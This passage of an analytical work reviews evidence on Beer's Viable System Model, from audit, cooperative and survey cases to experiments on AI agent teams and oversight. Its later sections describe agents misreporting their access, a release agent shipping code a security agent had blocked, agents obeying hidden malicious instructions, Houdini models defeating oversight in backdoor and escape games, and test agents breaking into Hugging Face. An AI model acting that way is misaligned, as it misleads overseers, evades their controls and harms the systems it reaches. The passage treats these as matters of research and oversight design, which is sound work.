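The coup ended Cybersyn, but people went on using Beer's model. Raúl Espejo, who had directed the project in Chile, later brought the model to Colombia's national audit office. A British food cooperative adopted it to avoid appointing bosses, and a Swiss consultancy taught it to companies. No coup cut these efforts short, so they could provide more evidence than Cybersyn did of how the design works over time, but most of the reports come from people who designed or sold the changes.

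### Colombia's audit office

The Colombian project ran from 1995 to 1998. Espejo (2001), in *Auditing as the dissolution of corruption*, argued with his colleagues that an organisation has to control itself and communicate well, and that inspections and information are not enough to control it. They attributed corruption partly to fragmented communication and proposed a recursive organisation of the state to remedy it.

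For the auditors, this led to a method called second-order auditing. A second-order auditor looks for faults in the controls an agency uses to find its own irregular contracts and payments, whereas an ordinary auditor looks for the irregularities directly. *Second-order auditing practices* (Reyes, 2001) describes how the office developed the method over three and a half years and applied it to a national institution. The project also trained hundreds of auditors and proposed structural changes to the audit office and to state enterprises.

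The method can achieve a lot with little effort. Suppose an agency signs 10,000 contracts a year and an auditor has time to read only 50. If the auditor instead examines the agency's controls and finds that one official can both choose a supplier and approve its invoices, splitting those powers affects all 10,000. But an agency can have sound controls on paper while its officials ignore them or collude to evade them, and the auditor would probably learn this only by reading some contracts. Likewise, the engineers in the clinic team would have to rerun some refunds as well as check that the payments lead has a procedure for reviewing them.

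Evidence on the results is thin. In *Observations on the development of cybernetic ideas in Colombia*, Bula (2004) reviewed three projects there, including the one at the audit office, and reported both failure and success. Bula also noted that causes are hard to connect with effects in social processes, which limits any verdict.

*Ex-fiscal watchdog's audit causes scandal* (Aronowitz, 2011) reported that the office had audited its own administration under the man who led it from 2006 to 2010, and had found misuse of public funds. The period audited began at least eight years after Espejo's project ended, so the case is weak evidence about second-order auditing. But the findings came out only after he had resigned, so an office that audits other bodies' controls evidently needs somebody to audit its own.

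The office has since added a preventive function, which identifies risks while public projects are under way. The OECD's *Preventive and concomitant control at Colombia's supreme audit institution* reviews this reform and includes advice on working better with internal control units. Second-order auditing had dealt with internal controls in the 1990s, so the project apparently didn't settle how a national auditor should relate to them.

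In *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, Espejo and Gill recommend that managers keep internal audits sporadic and infrequent, tell everyone concerned that the audits exist, and never audit below the next level down. They mainly want to protect trust, because frequent audits undermine a unit's own managers, secret ones look like spying, and audits from further up imply that trust has broken down at every level in between.

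These reasons apply only weakly to agents, which don't take offence. But the rule against reaching down several levels also exists because people at the top can't absorb so much detail, and that reason still applies. Yet if both the overseer of the refund group and the payments lead misjudge an agent's work, nobody else is allowed to look at it, and the rule also forbids random inspections from the top.

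### Two explanations of one cooperative

Suma, a wholefood wholesaler in Yorkshire, belongs to its worker-members and pays everyone the same rate. By about 1985 it had around 35 workers, who made decisions at a single weekly meeting. Walker (2020), in *The VSM Guide*, recalls that the meeting had become a shambles because there were too many people. If 35 people each speak for two minutes on one question, the discussion takes 70 minutes.

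Other cooperatives with this problem were electing managers and putting most members under their control. Walker, who worked at Suma, wrote to Beer asking whether the model required authority and obedience at any point. Beer assured him that it did not, and Walker began applying the model to Suma. He believes the result shows that an effective structure can be based on individual freedom.

Before he started, Walker had hoped to ask a small business what the model had done for it, but he couldn't find one. He relied instead on published cases, other consultants, and Beer, who reported efficiency gains of 30% to 60%. He was impressed by Chile, where he credits Beer with bringing about 75% of the economy into a single information system. Medina's figures are much lower, at about a quarter of the enterprises in the state and mixed sectors, so accounts of the model's success had evidently become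 exaggerated as people repeated them.

Suma has since done very well. McMahon and Novkovic (2021), in *Case Study*, report that it has more than 200 worker-members, no chief executive and a base wage about twice the industry norm in Yorkshire. But they quote its former personnel officer, Bob Cannell, as saying it was a "mess of conflict" until it changed how it recruited, trained and reviewed its members in the mid-1990s. That was about ten years after Walker turned to Beer, and the cooperative had hardly grown in between, since McMahon and Novkovic put its membership at just over 30 at that time. According to Cannell, business took off only after the new recruits arrived.

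As Suma grew, its decision-making bodies again had more work and information than they could process. The company secretary, Ross Hodgson, described participation in the quarterly general meetings as "tokenistic". In 2019 the members began to add more bodies with powers of their own. A board of nine replaced a management committee of six, and a separately elected council of nine can call a general meeting if it strongly disagrees with the board. Each of the three operating zones has a group of coordinators, and these groups also meet to coordinate across zones.

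The result looks much like Beer's design, and it supports the general argument that a growing organisation needs more places where people can make decisions. It is weaker evidence for Beer's five functions, because a cooperative can split up an unmanageable meeting without knowing anything about cybernetics.

Cannell reached the opposite conclusion to Walker. In *Complex Responsive Process Thinking*, a set of slides from when Suma had 140 members, he rejected systems-based management for worker cooperatives altogether. He argued that treating an organisation as a system implies a controller and the controlled, and that strategic plans kept failing. He attributed Suma's exports, which made up 13% of turnover, to workers' experience rather than to any plan. In his view, an organisation consists of the conversations between its people.

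Both men knew Suma from the inside, and its success can't show which of them was right. In a passage that McMahon and Novkovic quote, Cannell describes a packed canteen with free meals, where workers constantly talk to each other and visitors can't work out who is in charge. Much of the cooperative's coordination probably happens there. Copying Suma's zones and council in an agent team would leave out these conversations, so the designer would have to provide some substitute for them.

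### The consultancy's hundred projects

The largest collection of cases comes from the Malik Management Zentrum in St Gallen, Switzerland, where Pfiffner and his colleagues carried out more than 100 consulting and training projects over seven years. In *Five experiences with the viable system model*, Pfiffner (2010) drew on these projects and reported that interest was growing among chief executives, and that most managers learned the model's vocabulary quickly and then considered the model reliable and not too difficult to apply.

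Pfiffner had worked on these projects and the consultancy earned its income from them, so both had an interest in a favourable result. The report also mostly covers how managers received the model, and a manager may find a diagram clear and useful without noticing more of the organisation's failures. Pfiffner called for more research on how the model performs in practice.

### Circles with two links

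Other designs also nest self-governing units but don't use Beer's five functions. Gerard Endenburg, a Dutch engineer, developed one, sociocracy, at his family's electrical company from about 1970. Employees belong to circles, each of which sets policy for its own work. A circle adopts a proposal when no member has a reasoned objection. Two people connect each circle to the next one up: a leader chosen by the higher circle and a representative elected by the lower one. Both take part in the decisions of both circles.

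The second link helps oversight because bad news doesn't have to go through the leader. It helps less if both people tend to leave out the same problems, which is likely when they share the circle's work and often its interests.

According to a well-known story, Endenburg's company lost much of its work in a shipbuilding slump in the 1970s. Management planned layoffs, but an employee suggested that the idle workers look for new customers instead. The suggestion went up through the circles, and the company avoided most of the layoffs. If the story is accurate, the circles carried a proposal from the shop floor to people who could act on it in time. But it is a single case, told mainly by advocates of the method. The employee also had every reason to press the idea, while someone who has to report their own mistake has much less reason to speak up.

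Brian Robertson, an American software entrepreneur, built on similar ideas in Holacracy, which has a written constitution and assigns authority to roles instead of job titles. Its best-known user was the online shoe retailer Zappos, which had about 1,500 employees and began adopting it in 2013. In 2015 the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, offered severance pay to staff who did not want to work this way. About 18% had taken a payment by January 2016.

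That figure mainly reflects morale and the appeal of the offer, though critics often cite it as proof that Holacracy failed. Some people may have taken the money because they were planning to leave anyway. High turnover also doesn't show whether serious problems reached the right people more or less often than before. It could affect oversight indirectly, because experienced staff who leave take with them their knowledge of what usually goes wrong, but nobody appears to have measured this at Zappos.

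Ethan Bernstein and three co-authors reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that Zappos had gone from 150 departmental units to 500 circles, and that the average employee had 7.4 roles. This increased the number of pairs of units from 11,175 to 124,750. The units in most pairs never need to deal with each other, but every extra boundary is another place where each side can assume that the other is handling a problem. Quartz reported in 2020 that Zappos had quietly backed away from Holacracy and brought back managers.

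The publishing platform Medium stopped using Holacracy in 2016. Andy Doyle, who ran its operations, said the company had found it hard to coordinate work at scale. Large projects that involved several functions took a long time to agree on and caused division, and the method required a lot of record-keeping. This is one manager's account, without measurements, but Medium had publicly supported the method and had no obvious reason to invent these problems.

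Doyle's complaint about records may matter less for agents, which can write and search them easily. His complaint about coordination is more serious. Holacracy gave Medium's circles clear authority over their own work, but problems arose in work that no single circle owned. Beer assigned such coordination to Systems Two and Three, so he could have said that Medium's System Two was too weak. Either way, dividing Medium into self-governing circles did not by itself provide the coordination they needed.

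### A survey of 261 managers

Because individual cases can't show how often a design works, Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, surveyed managers at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria. They collected 349 complete questionnaires, of which 261 met their quality criteria. Respondents, mostly senior managers, rated how well developed Beer's functions were in their own company, division or business unit. They also rated its culture on eleven scales, such as open to closed and modest to arrogant, and the study used the culture score as a proxy for viability.

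The table gives the regression coefficients, which estimate how each function relates to the culture score when the others stay the same.

| Function | All 261 firms | 181 firms with 50 or more people | 80 smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System Two | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| System Three | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System Four | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
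| System Five | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

In the full sample, four of the five functions had a significant positive association with culture. The exception was System Three, which manages the whole organisation's current work. Its coefficient was slightly negative overall, and clearly negative and statistically significant in small firms.

This doesn't mean that central management harms a firm. Taken alone, System Three had a positive correlation of about 0.4 with culture. The coefficient turned negative only when the analysis accounted for the other functions, on which firms with high System Three scores also tended to do well. The result suggests that, among firms with equally good coordination, planning and values, those with more central management didn't have a better culture.

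Schwaninger and Scheef suspected that central management had changed its form, and that companies now do this work through teams and through distributed or virtual structures, which their questions did not capture. This may be right, since the questions asked about things like binding targets, cost accounts and central allocation of resources. But they offered no separate evidence for it, and the theory is hard to test if a failed prediction is blamed only on the questionnaire. They had also ruled out faulty questions, because they had derived the questions carefully from the theory.

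A simpler explanation is that managers may dislike targets and financial reports, and so think less well of the culture in firms that have many of them. An overseer can be useful even if it is unpopular, but a culture score would measure only its unpopularity.

The survey was even less informative about the audit channel. The answers about audits and those about System Three were not statistically distinct, so the researchers merged them. The audit questions covered internal audits and special studies, but also sports events, excursions and chats over coffee. Beer would have accepted informal contact as a source of information that bypasses reports, but a firm could score well on several of these questions without anyone inspecting a unit's work. One of the System Three questions was about alarm thresholds, but the researchers averaged its answers with the rest. The survey therefore can't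 show whether audits or alarms help an organisation catch failures.

### What the survey could not test

None of the eight hypotheses concerned recursion. Each manager described a single unit, and the researchers did not compare organisations that repeat the five functions at every level with organisations that have them only at the top. Cybersyn's team had also left out the recursive part of the design. The researchers did ask managers how much autonomy the basic units had, but this was one of five questions that made up the System One score.

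The eighth hypothesis, that firms with uneven scores across the functions would be less viable, came closest to Beer's axioms, which call for the functions to balance one another. The researchers found no significant effect, so a firm with one strong function and four weak ones did no worse than its average score would suggest. The test was rough, because the spread of questionnaire scores is a poor measure of balance between varieties, but it gave the axioms no support.

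The managers supplied both scores in every correlation. A manager who likes the company may rate its planning, values and openness highly without examining any of them. If that general opinion accounts for 40% of the variation in each score, any two scores will have a correlation of 0.4, even if nothing else connects them. The published correlations between the functions and culture range from 0.37 to about 0.5, so a general opinion of this strength could produce most of the association. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledged the problem and recommended that future studies use different informants for the functions and for culture.

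They also tried three financial measures of success, including growth compared with the industry average. These measures are less subjective than culture, but the findings were inconclusive. The researchers' explanation was that the measures covered past results, which present management can't have caused. That objection is fair, but it means the positive findings rest entirely on how managers described their firms' culture.

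The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper counts a function as strong if it scores above 3 on a five-point scale. By that standard, four organisations had four strong functions, 15 had three, 34 had two, 88 had one and 212 had none. These add up to 353, more than the 261 usable questionnaires or the 349 collected. The paper's average of 0.61 strong functions also matches a total of 353, so the descriptive figures and the main regressions seem to cover different sets of questionnaires. This probably doesn't change the direction of the results, but the paper should have included an explanation.

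The counts also raise a question about Beer's central claim that an organisation needs all five functions to survive. The average firm in the survey was 53 years old, yet 212 organisations had no strong function and none had five strong ones. A defender could reply that a weak function may still be enough to survive on, or that the questionnaire measured the functions badly. Both replies are reasonable, but if the questionnaire measured badly, the favourable results are less reliable too.

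Schwaninger and Scheef nevertheless concluded that their study "strongly corroborates" the model, including the claim that its conditions are necessary and sufficient. Positive correlations can't establish necessity or sufficiency. A researcher testing the claim would look for healthy organisations that lack one of the five functions, and for organisations that collapsed despite having all five. A survey at a business congress is unlikely to reach anyone from an organisation that collapsed.

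### Smaller quantitative studies

Two earlier dissertations, which Schwaninger and Scheef summarise, had also tried to test the model with data. In 2006 Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups and received 104 completed questionnaires. The results were ambiguous, apart from a significant positive effect of System Four, the function for monitoring the outside world and the future. Many founders struggled to tell Systems Three, Four and Five apart, which is understandable when one person does all three jobs.

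In the other dissertation, from 2005, B. Frost studied communities of practice at Siemens, groups of employees who share knowledge about a common field. Frost found a strong correlation between the model's functions and the communities' long-term survival. Survival is much closer to what Beer meant by viability than a modest or open culture is. But a discussion group that closes does little damage, so its survival is no evidence of how well an organisation detects dangerous failures.

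In *Quantitative analysis of viable systems model on software projects*, Puche Regaliza (2015) studied work more like the clinic team's. He approached 42 technology companies in the Spanish region of Castilla y León, and 40 agreed to an interview of about 75 minutes on their most recently completed project. He judged success by deadline, cost and quality. Systems One and Four had significant positive effects on success. System Three had a positive effect and Systems Two and Five had negative effects, but none of these three was significant.

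He suggested that the units in these projects worked so closely together that they needed little formal coordination, and that rigid coordination might do harm in an unstable environment. This would count against a design that relies heavily on System Two. However, forty projects are very few for a statistical model with this many variables, as he recognised, and an effect that isn't significant in a sample this small may still be large. He also dropped questions that fitted the model poorly, which tends to make the remaining ones look better than they are. The finding that the five functions explained 79% of the variation in success needs similar caution.

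Pfiffner, the consultant who reported on the Malik projects, later used a questionnaire to assess 135 institutions and found a strong link between low scores on Beer's conditions and organisational crises (*System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, 2017). He treated weak functions as the cause, but a crisis could also weaken those functions, because an organisation in crisis may cut its planning staff and stop holding coordination meetings. Rating organisations before a crisis and comparing the ratings with what happened later would help to separate the two explanations.

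Among the studies that reported on the functions separately, System Four has the most consistent support, with a significant positive effect in the survey of start-ups, the software projects and the 2016 survey. System Three had no such effect in the last two. This is awkward for overseeing agents, because System Three, the function that monitors the units, has the least support, while System Four looks outwards. The support for System Four is also weak evidence for Beer's model over others, since almost any theory of management would predict that firms benefit from monitoring their customers and competitors.

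Such tests are rare in this field. Puche Regaliza cites a 1996 review by van der Zouwen, who found that only about five of 44 cybernetic studies (12%) used data to test hypotheses drawn from theory.

### Where the failures went

The literature on Beer's model consists mostly of successes. Schwaninger and Scheef remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had published an unsuccessful application, but there are exceptions. Bula had written about failure as well as success in Colombia twelve years earlier, in *Kybernetes*, a journal that regularly carries work on Beer's ideas. Medina's history of Cybersyn also describes late data, reluctant managers and workers who had never heard of the project.

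Such a record would be very surprising if people reported every outcome. If one application in ten failed, the chance that 100 independent applications would all succeed would be about 1 in 38,000. It is far more likely that some failed and nobody wrote them up. A consultant gains no clients by describing a failed project, the client may not want it made public, and a manager who abandons the model has little reason to write about it.

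A reader therefore can't work out a success rate from the published cases. Ten favourable reports could come from ten applications or from a hundred. More reports of the same kind don't solve this problem, although advocates have treated them as further support for the model. *Design for viable organizations* (Schwaninger, 2006) presents a range of case studies as corroborating the model's claim. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (Schwaninger, 2018) combines case studies with a large empirical study and concludes that the results justify high confidence in the model.

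The model's generality makes failures easier to overlook. Achterbergh and Vriens (2011), in *Cybernetically sound organizational structures II*, point out that Beer specified what the five functions must achieve but not the structure needed to achieve it. They give the example of an energy company whose wind, solar and water units share a few specialists in high-voltage work and must avoid booking the same person twice. Suppose the company introduces a planning system for this, and the double bookings continue. An advocate could say that the company had not applied the model, because it never had a working System Two, and the case would then not count as a failure of the model.

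Achterbergh and Vriens see the lack of a prescribed structure as a gap that another theory can fill, and they recommend the work of the Dutch organisation theorist Ulbo de Sitter. Prescribing a structure would also make the model easier to test, because a specific structure can turn out to be wrong.

A public register would solve much of the selection problem if consultants listed each project before it began, stated which structure they intended to build and which outcomes would count as failure, and reported the result whatever it was. Companies would still differ, and nobody can run Suma twice, once with Beer's model and once without. Researchers can come much closer to that comparison with agent teams, because they can give a nested team and a differently organised team the same task hundreds of times and plant the same faults in both.

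## Experiments and measurements on AI agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest controlled comparisons of differently organised agent teams, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though much stronger ones have since overtaken them. The researchers kept prompts, tools and the total computing budget the same, so differences in the results should come mainly from how the teams were organised.

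One design was a single agent. In independent teams, several agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that divided the work and checked the results before combining them. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their agents could message each other.

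### How much errors grew

The table gives averages across all six kinds of task. The last column divides each design's failure rate by that of a single agent.

| Design | Turns per task | Error factor | Tasks completed | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
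| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The error factors estimate, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't count mistakes, so they don't show that agents without an overseer make 17 times as many mistakes or that an orchestrator removes most of them. The factor is also hard to interpret for independent teams, which had no coordination failures in the study's classification because they did not coordinate. Their rate of factual errors was only 4.6% above a single agent's.

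The relative failure rates are a better guide, and they differ far less. Kim, Gu and colleagues put them at about 1.1 to 1.3, although the average completion rates in the table give 0.98 to 1.18. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor did not significantly predict performance.

Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. However, centralised teams completed no more tasks than a single agent, despite taking almost four times as many turns.

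### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and centralised teams scored 63.1%. In a team, one agent could read company filings while a second followed regulatory news and a third assessed the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent scored 56.8% and centralised teams scored 28.2%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and one to do the crafting.

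This supports Beer's advice to build organisations from units that do whole pieces of work, but almost any theory of organisation would recommend the same. The results on types of error are more relevant to oversight. Centralised teams were best at avoiding omissions, in which an agent ignores something already established. The baseline omission rate was between 15.8% and 25.2%, and an orchestrator reduced it to 8.3%. An orchestrator that reads everyone's findings can notice that one agent has ignored what another found, a failure that can't be seen in any single unit's work. But the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents. A coordinating agent above thirty subteams would have to rely on summaries, so it might miss such omissions.

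Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. This may not count against Beer, who expected direct links between units to relieve the people at the top, because his favourite examples of coordination were timetables and shared rules, which make conversation less necessary. The hybrid teams had more conversation, and the experiment didn't test a team with a good timetable.

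Kim, Gu and colleagues also varied which agents in a team ran on the stronger models. In the web research task, centralised teams with strong working agents and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak working agents and a strong orchestrator, for all three developers' models. If this holds more widely, a designer with a limited budget should improve the working agents before the orchestrator. But this result is about completing tasks, and a weak orchestrator may be much worse at noticing when a strong agent does something harmful.

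The study's most general conclusion is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so this would rule out teams for many present uses. The rule gave the right answer for 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, but the statistical term for the effect was no longer significant when the analysis allowed for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The rule also applies to tasks that one agent can attempt within a small budget, here an average of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial. The Navier–Stokes problem, on which OpenAI used 10,000 agents, is not such a task.

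### How large a unit should be

In a smaller test, Kim, Gu and colleagues increased the team size to nine. Teams running on the weaker of two Google models did best with seven agents. With the stronger model, centralised teams gained little from having more than five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar optimum for teams that build applications. Tokens used per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. The study measured token use rather than oversight, so a team of eight may still be hard to oversee.

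The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. For a team of n agents, the curve that best fitted the data was

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and, extended far beyond the data, about 7,700 for a single team of 100. Ten teams of ten, plus an eleventh made up of their leads, would need about 1,700 turns by the same formula, a reduction of more than three-quarters. This assumes that agents in different teams need to deal with each other only through their leads, and the formula does not measure what the leads would fail to pass on.

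### What a test of recursion would need

None of these experiments compares a full recursive design with a flat one. The centralised teams came closest, but they had one orchestrator with a single level of agents below it, and no audit channel or alarm that bypassed the orchestrator. The experiments also scored finished tasks, so they do not show how many failures reached an overseer who could have acted on them.

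Researchers could test this directly by planting the same faults in a nested team and in a flat team with one overseer, then counting how many led to the right response in time. Some faults should sit inside one unit, some should affect many units slightly, and some should arise only between units, because a design could do well on one kind and badly on another. Such a test would be feasible. If one design caught 80% of the faults and the other 90%, about 200 independent faults in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

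Both teams would also need the same amount of computing. In their critical review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point to comparisons with equal computing that cast doubt on some of the gains reported for teams. Those gains may come from the extra computing rather than from how the agents were organised. A nested team of 1,000 agents with 111 overseers would have an unfair advantage over a flat team with one overseer unless the flat team could use the same extra computing for something useful, such as more thorough tests.

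### Whether agents check each other's work

Other researchers classify failures from the records of agent teams. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used scheme from 2025, groups 14 kinds of failure under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Such a list shows where to look for faults, but not how often a checking agent misses them. The best figures on that are still Cuadron and Gupta's, in which most of the reviewing agents accepted at least 77% of wrong code.

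How a team is organised affects which of these failures it is prone to. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In a pipeline, where each agent passed its work to the next, later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the team committed to a confident answer. In a team whose members criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, but they suggest that neither a pipeline nor group discussion guarantees that work is really checked.

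*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent had its own files, tools and permissions, and acted for a different person or organisation. The agents' interests were aligned in about three-quarters of the 488 scenarios, so most of the scenarios resemble subteams that share a goal but can't see each other's work.

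The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they never fetched a document again or reran a query to check a claim. In one run, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have reached the web with a script. When other agents accept a false report like this, no agent tries to get access again.

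Agents also failed to act on problems they had noticed. A shopping agent saw that a warehouse record contradicted a merchant's claim that an item was out of stock, but gave up on the purchase anyway. In a software release, the security agent marked a package as malicious and wrote "BLOCK". The release agent received the warning but shipped the code anyway, and nothing in the system stopped it. In the clinic team, a rule that lets any lead block a release would be just as ineffective if the release tool did not enforce it.

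Other failures occurred because agents with a full directory of colleagues often contacted none of them unless the task specified which colleague held the missing document. One agent working on a competition case wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although a colleague it had never contacted held the report. A lead agent's statement that "no information was available" is therefore weak evidence that the information did not exist. Lead agents also filed their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

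Automated checks worked better. When the system itself compared two results and returned a failure, the agents had to deal with the discrepancy. This suggests that an agent team's audit channel should be a program or scheduled task with its own access to the evidence, since telling lead agents to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

Analysis agents did much of the tagging. People validated the important labels, but Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that they may have missed some failures. They claim to show which failures occur, not how often. No agent rechecked a claim, but nobody had told the agents to do so in these tasks.

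Many of these problems did not show up in scores for finished work. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but one of them had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault and scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing agent teams, similarly reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so an alarm triggered only by crashes would miss them. *MAESTRO* also found that AI judges given a team's final answer and the correct one disagreed about what had gone wrong, so it is hard to trace a fault from the final answer alone.

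### Chains of weaker overseers

A nested design also depends on the overseers being trustworthy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled a related problem in which a weak but trusted model has to oversee a much stronger one. The trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. They call this nested scalable oversight.

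Their model treats each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points higher than its opponent has a 91% chance of winning. Under the model's assumptions, a player's rating in a particular game stays flat until its general ability is high enough to understand the game, then rises linearly with that ability, and levels off once further ability brings no benefit. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

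Extra steps therefore narrow the ability gap at each step, but they also mean that more steps can fail. Which effect is larger depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both players are equally able. The table shows the model's results for a total ability gap of 400 points, assuming that each player gains one point of skill for every point of general ability.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
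|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

The overseer's advantage matters much more here than the number of steps. Intermediate steps help more when the gap is wider. With a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 600, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 62% with six. When the overseer has no advantage, a single step is always best.

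Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge chose between two opposing arguments without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a harmful function in a program and another tried to spot it. In Wargames, an AI company's monitor tried to stop the company's AI from escaping in a simulated story. For a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, their model predicted that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

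These rates are low, and the Debate figure is hardly better than a judge would get by tossing a coin. They are also predictions, because the researchers ran only single steps and calculated the rest. The rates can't be read as forecasts for a real organisation, because the games were simple, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the Houdinis were instructed to defeat the oversight, unlike most agents in a working team.

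The games do show that who benefits from greater ability depends on the task. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. A designer may therefore gain more from changing what the overseer judges or what it can see than from adding a level of oversight.

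The model's intermediate steps help because each one reduces the difference in ability, but a growing agent team adds levels because one overseer can't handle all the work. If all the levels run on the same AI model, there is no difference to reduce, and extra levels only add links that can fail. When the overseer has a 400-point advantage at each link, oversight succeeds at each link 91% of the time and across three links in a row 75% of the time.

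A real hierarchy also has branches. The team of 1,000 agents described earlier has one top overseer, ten in the middle and 100 local ones, so 110 links connect an overseer to the one above. If each link is 99% reliable and they fail independently, there is a 98% chance that both links above a given local overseer hold, but only a 33% chance that all 110 hold. The person at the top could have good reason to trust almost any branch and still expect an unreliable overseer in at least one of them.

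Multiplying the links' probabilities in this way suits the question of whether overseers stay trustworthy, but it is too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes, because a higher level can sometimes catch what a lower one missed. It also assumes that steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues note that dependence between real steps could make errors either accumulate or fade. Overseers that share a model may all stay sound or all fail together, which makes a fully sound team more likely but means a failure would affect many more overseers.

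### Public failures coded by layer

All these studies use artificial tasks. *The CASE Framework* adds data on 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents outside the laboratory between 2023 and July 2026. It sorts controls into four layers, covering single agents, groups of interacting agents, people who supervise agents, and the operation of a whole fleet. It assigns each failure a primary layer, the first one that would have stopped the failure if it had worked properly, and secondary layers for other controls that were involved.

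Of the 62 failures, 51 (82%) involved more than one layer. The layers are kinds of control, not units of an organisation, so this is not evidence that failures spread from agent to agent. When a single agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the failure can involve three layers if the agent's own safeguards, its human supervisor and the company's monitoring all failed to stop it. The layer for interactions between agents was involved in only 17 cases (27%) and was primary in seven, while the single-agent layer was primary in 52.

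The coding is also open to doubt because the researchers used their own framework, and nearly any harmful incident looks as if one more control could have stopped it. AI models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. Agreement was high between codings from two differently worded prompts to one model (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but lower with a model from another company (0.64). Resolving the disagreements with that second model added 12 of the final 62 cases, about a fifth of the collection.

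The paper predicted that many failures would belong primarily to the layers for interacting agents and human supervision, but it reports that only nine did. Public records probably contain too few failures of interaction, because large agent teams are new and such failures are hard to see from outside. The available tools may make them even harder to see. According to their documentation, none of 22 products for running and monitoring agents fully covered interactions between agents, and only three covered them in part.

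The paper also scored 35 companies' deployments from public descriptions, and all of them fell in its lowest maturity band. This is partly because the formula adds 60% of the weakest layer's score to 40% of the average. None of the 35 had published evidence of controls on interactions between agents, so each had a weakest score of zero. A company with half marks on the other three layers would score 0.15, below the 0.25 needed to leave the lowest band. The scoring also treated anything unpublished as absent, and companies have little reason to publish how they monitor their agents. Thirty of the 35 would have reached the next band with published evidence of the most basic controls on interactions, such as a monitored map of which agents affect which.

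## Incidents and working deployments of AI agent teams

Few of the public failures in that collection began between agents. A much larger failure of this kind took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident at the same time.

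The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of them, each with its own task, and meant them to have no contact with each other. The incident shows what an overseer of many agents may have to detect. It can't show whether Beer's design works, because no agent supervised another, so this was not a team built on that design.

### How isolated agents became a team

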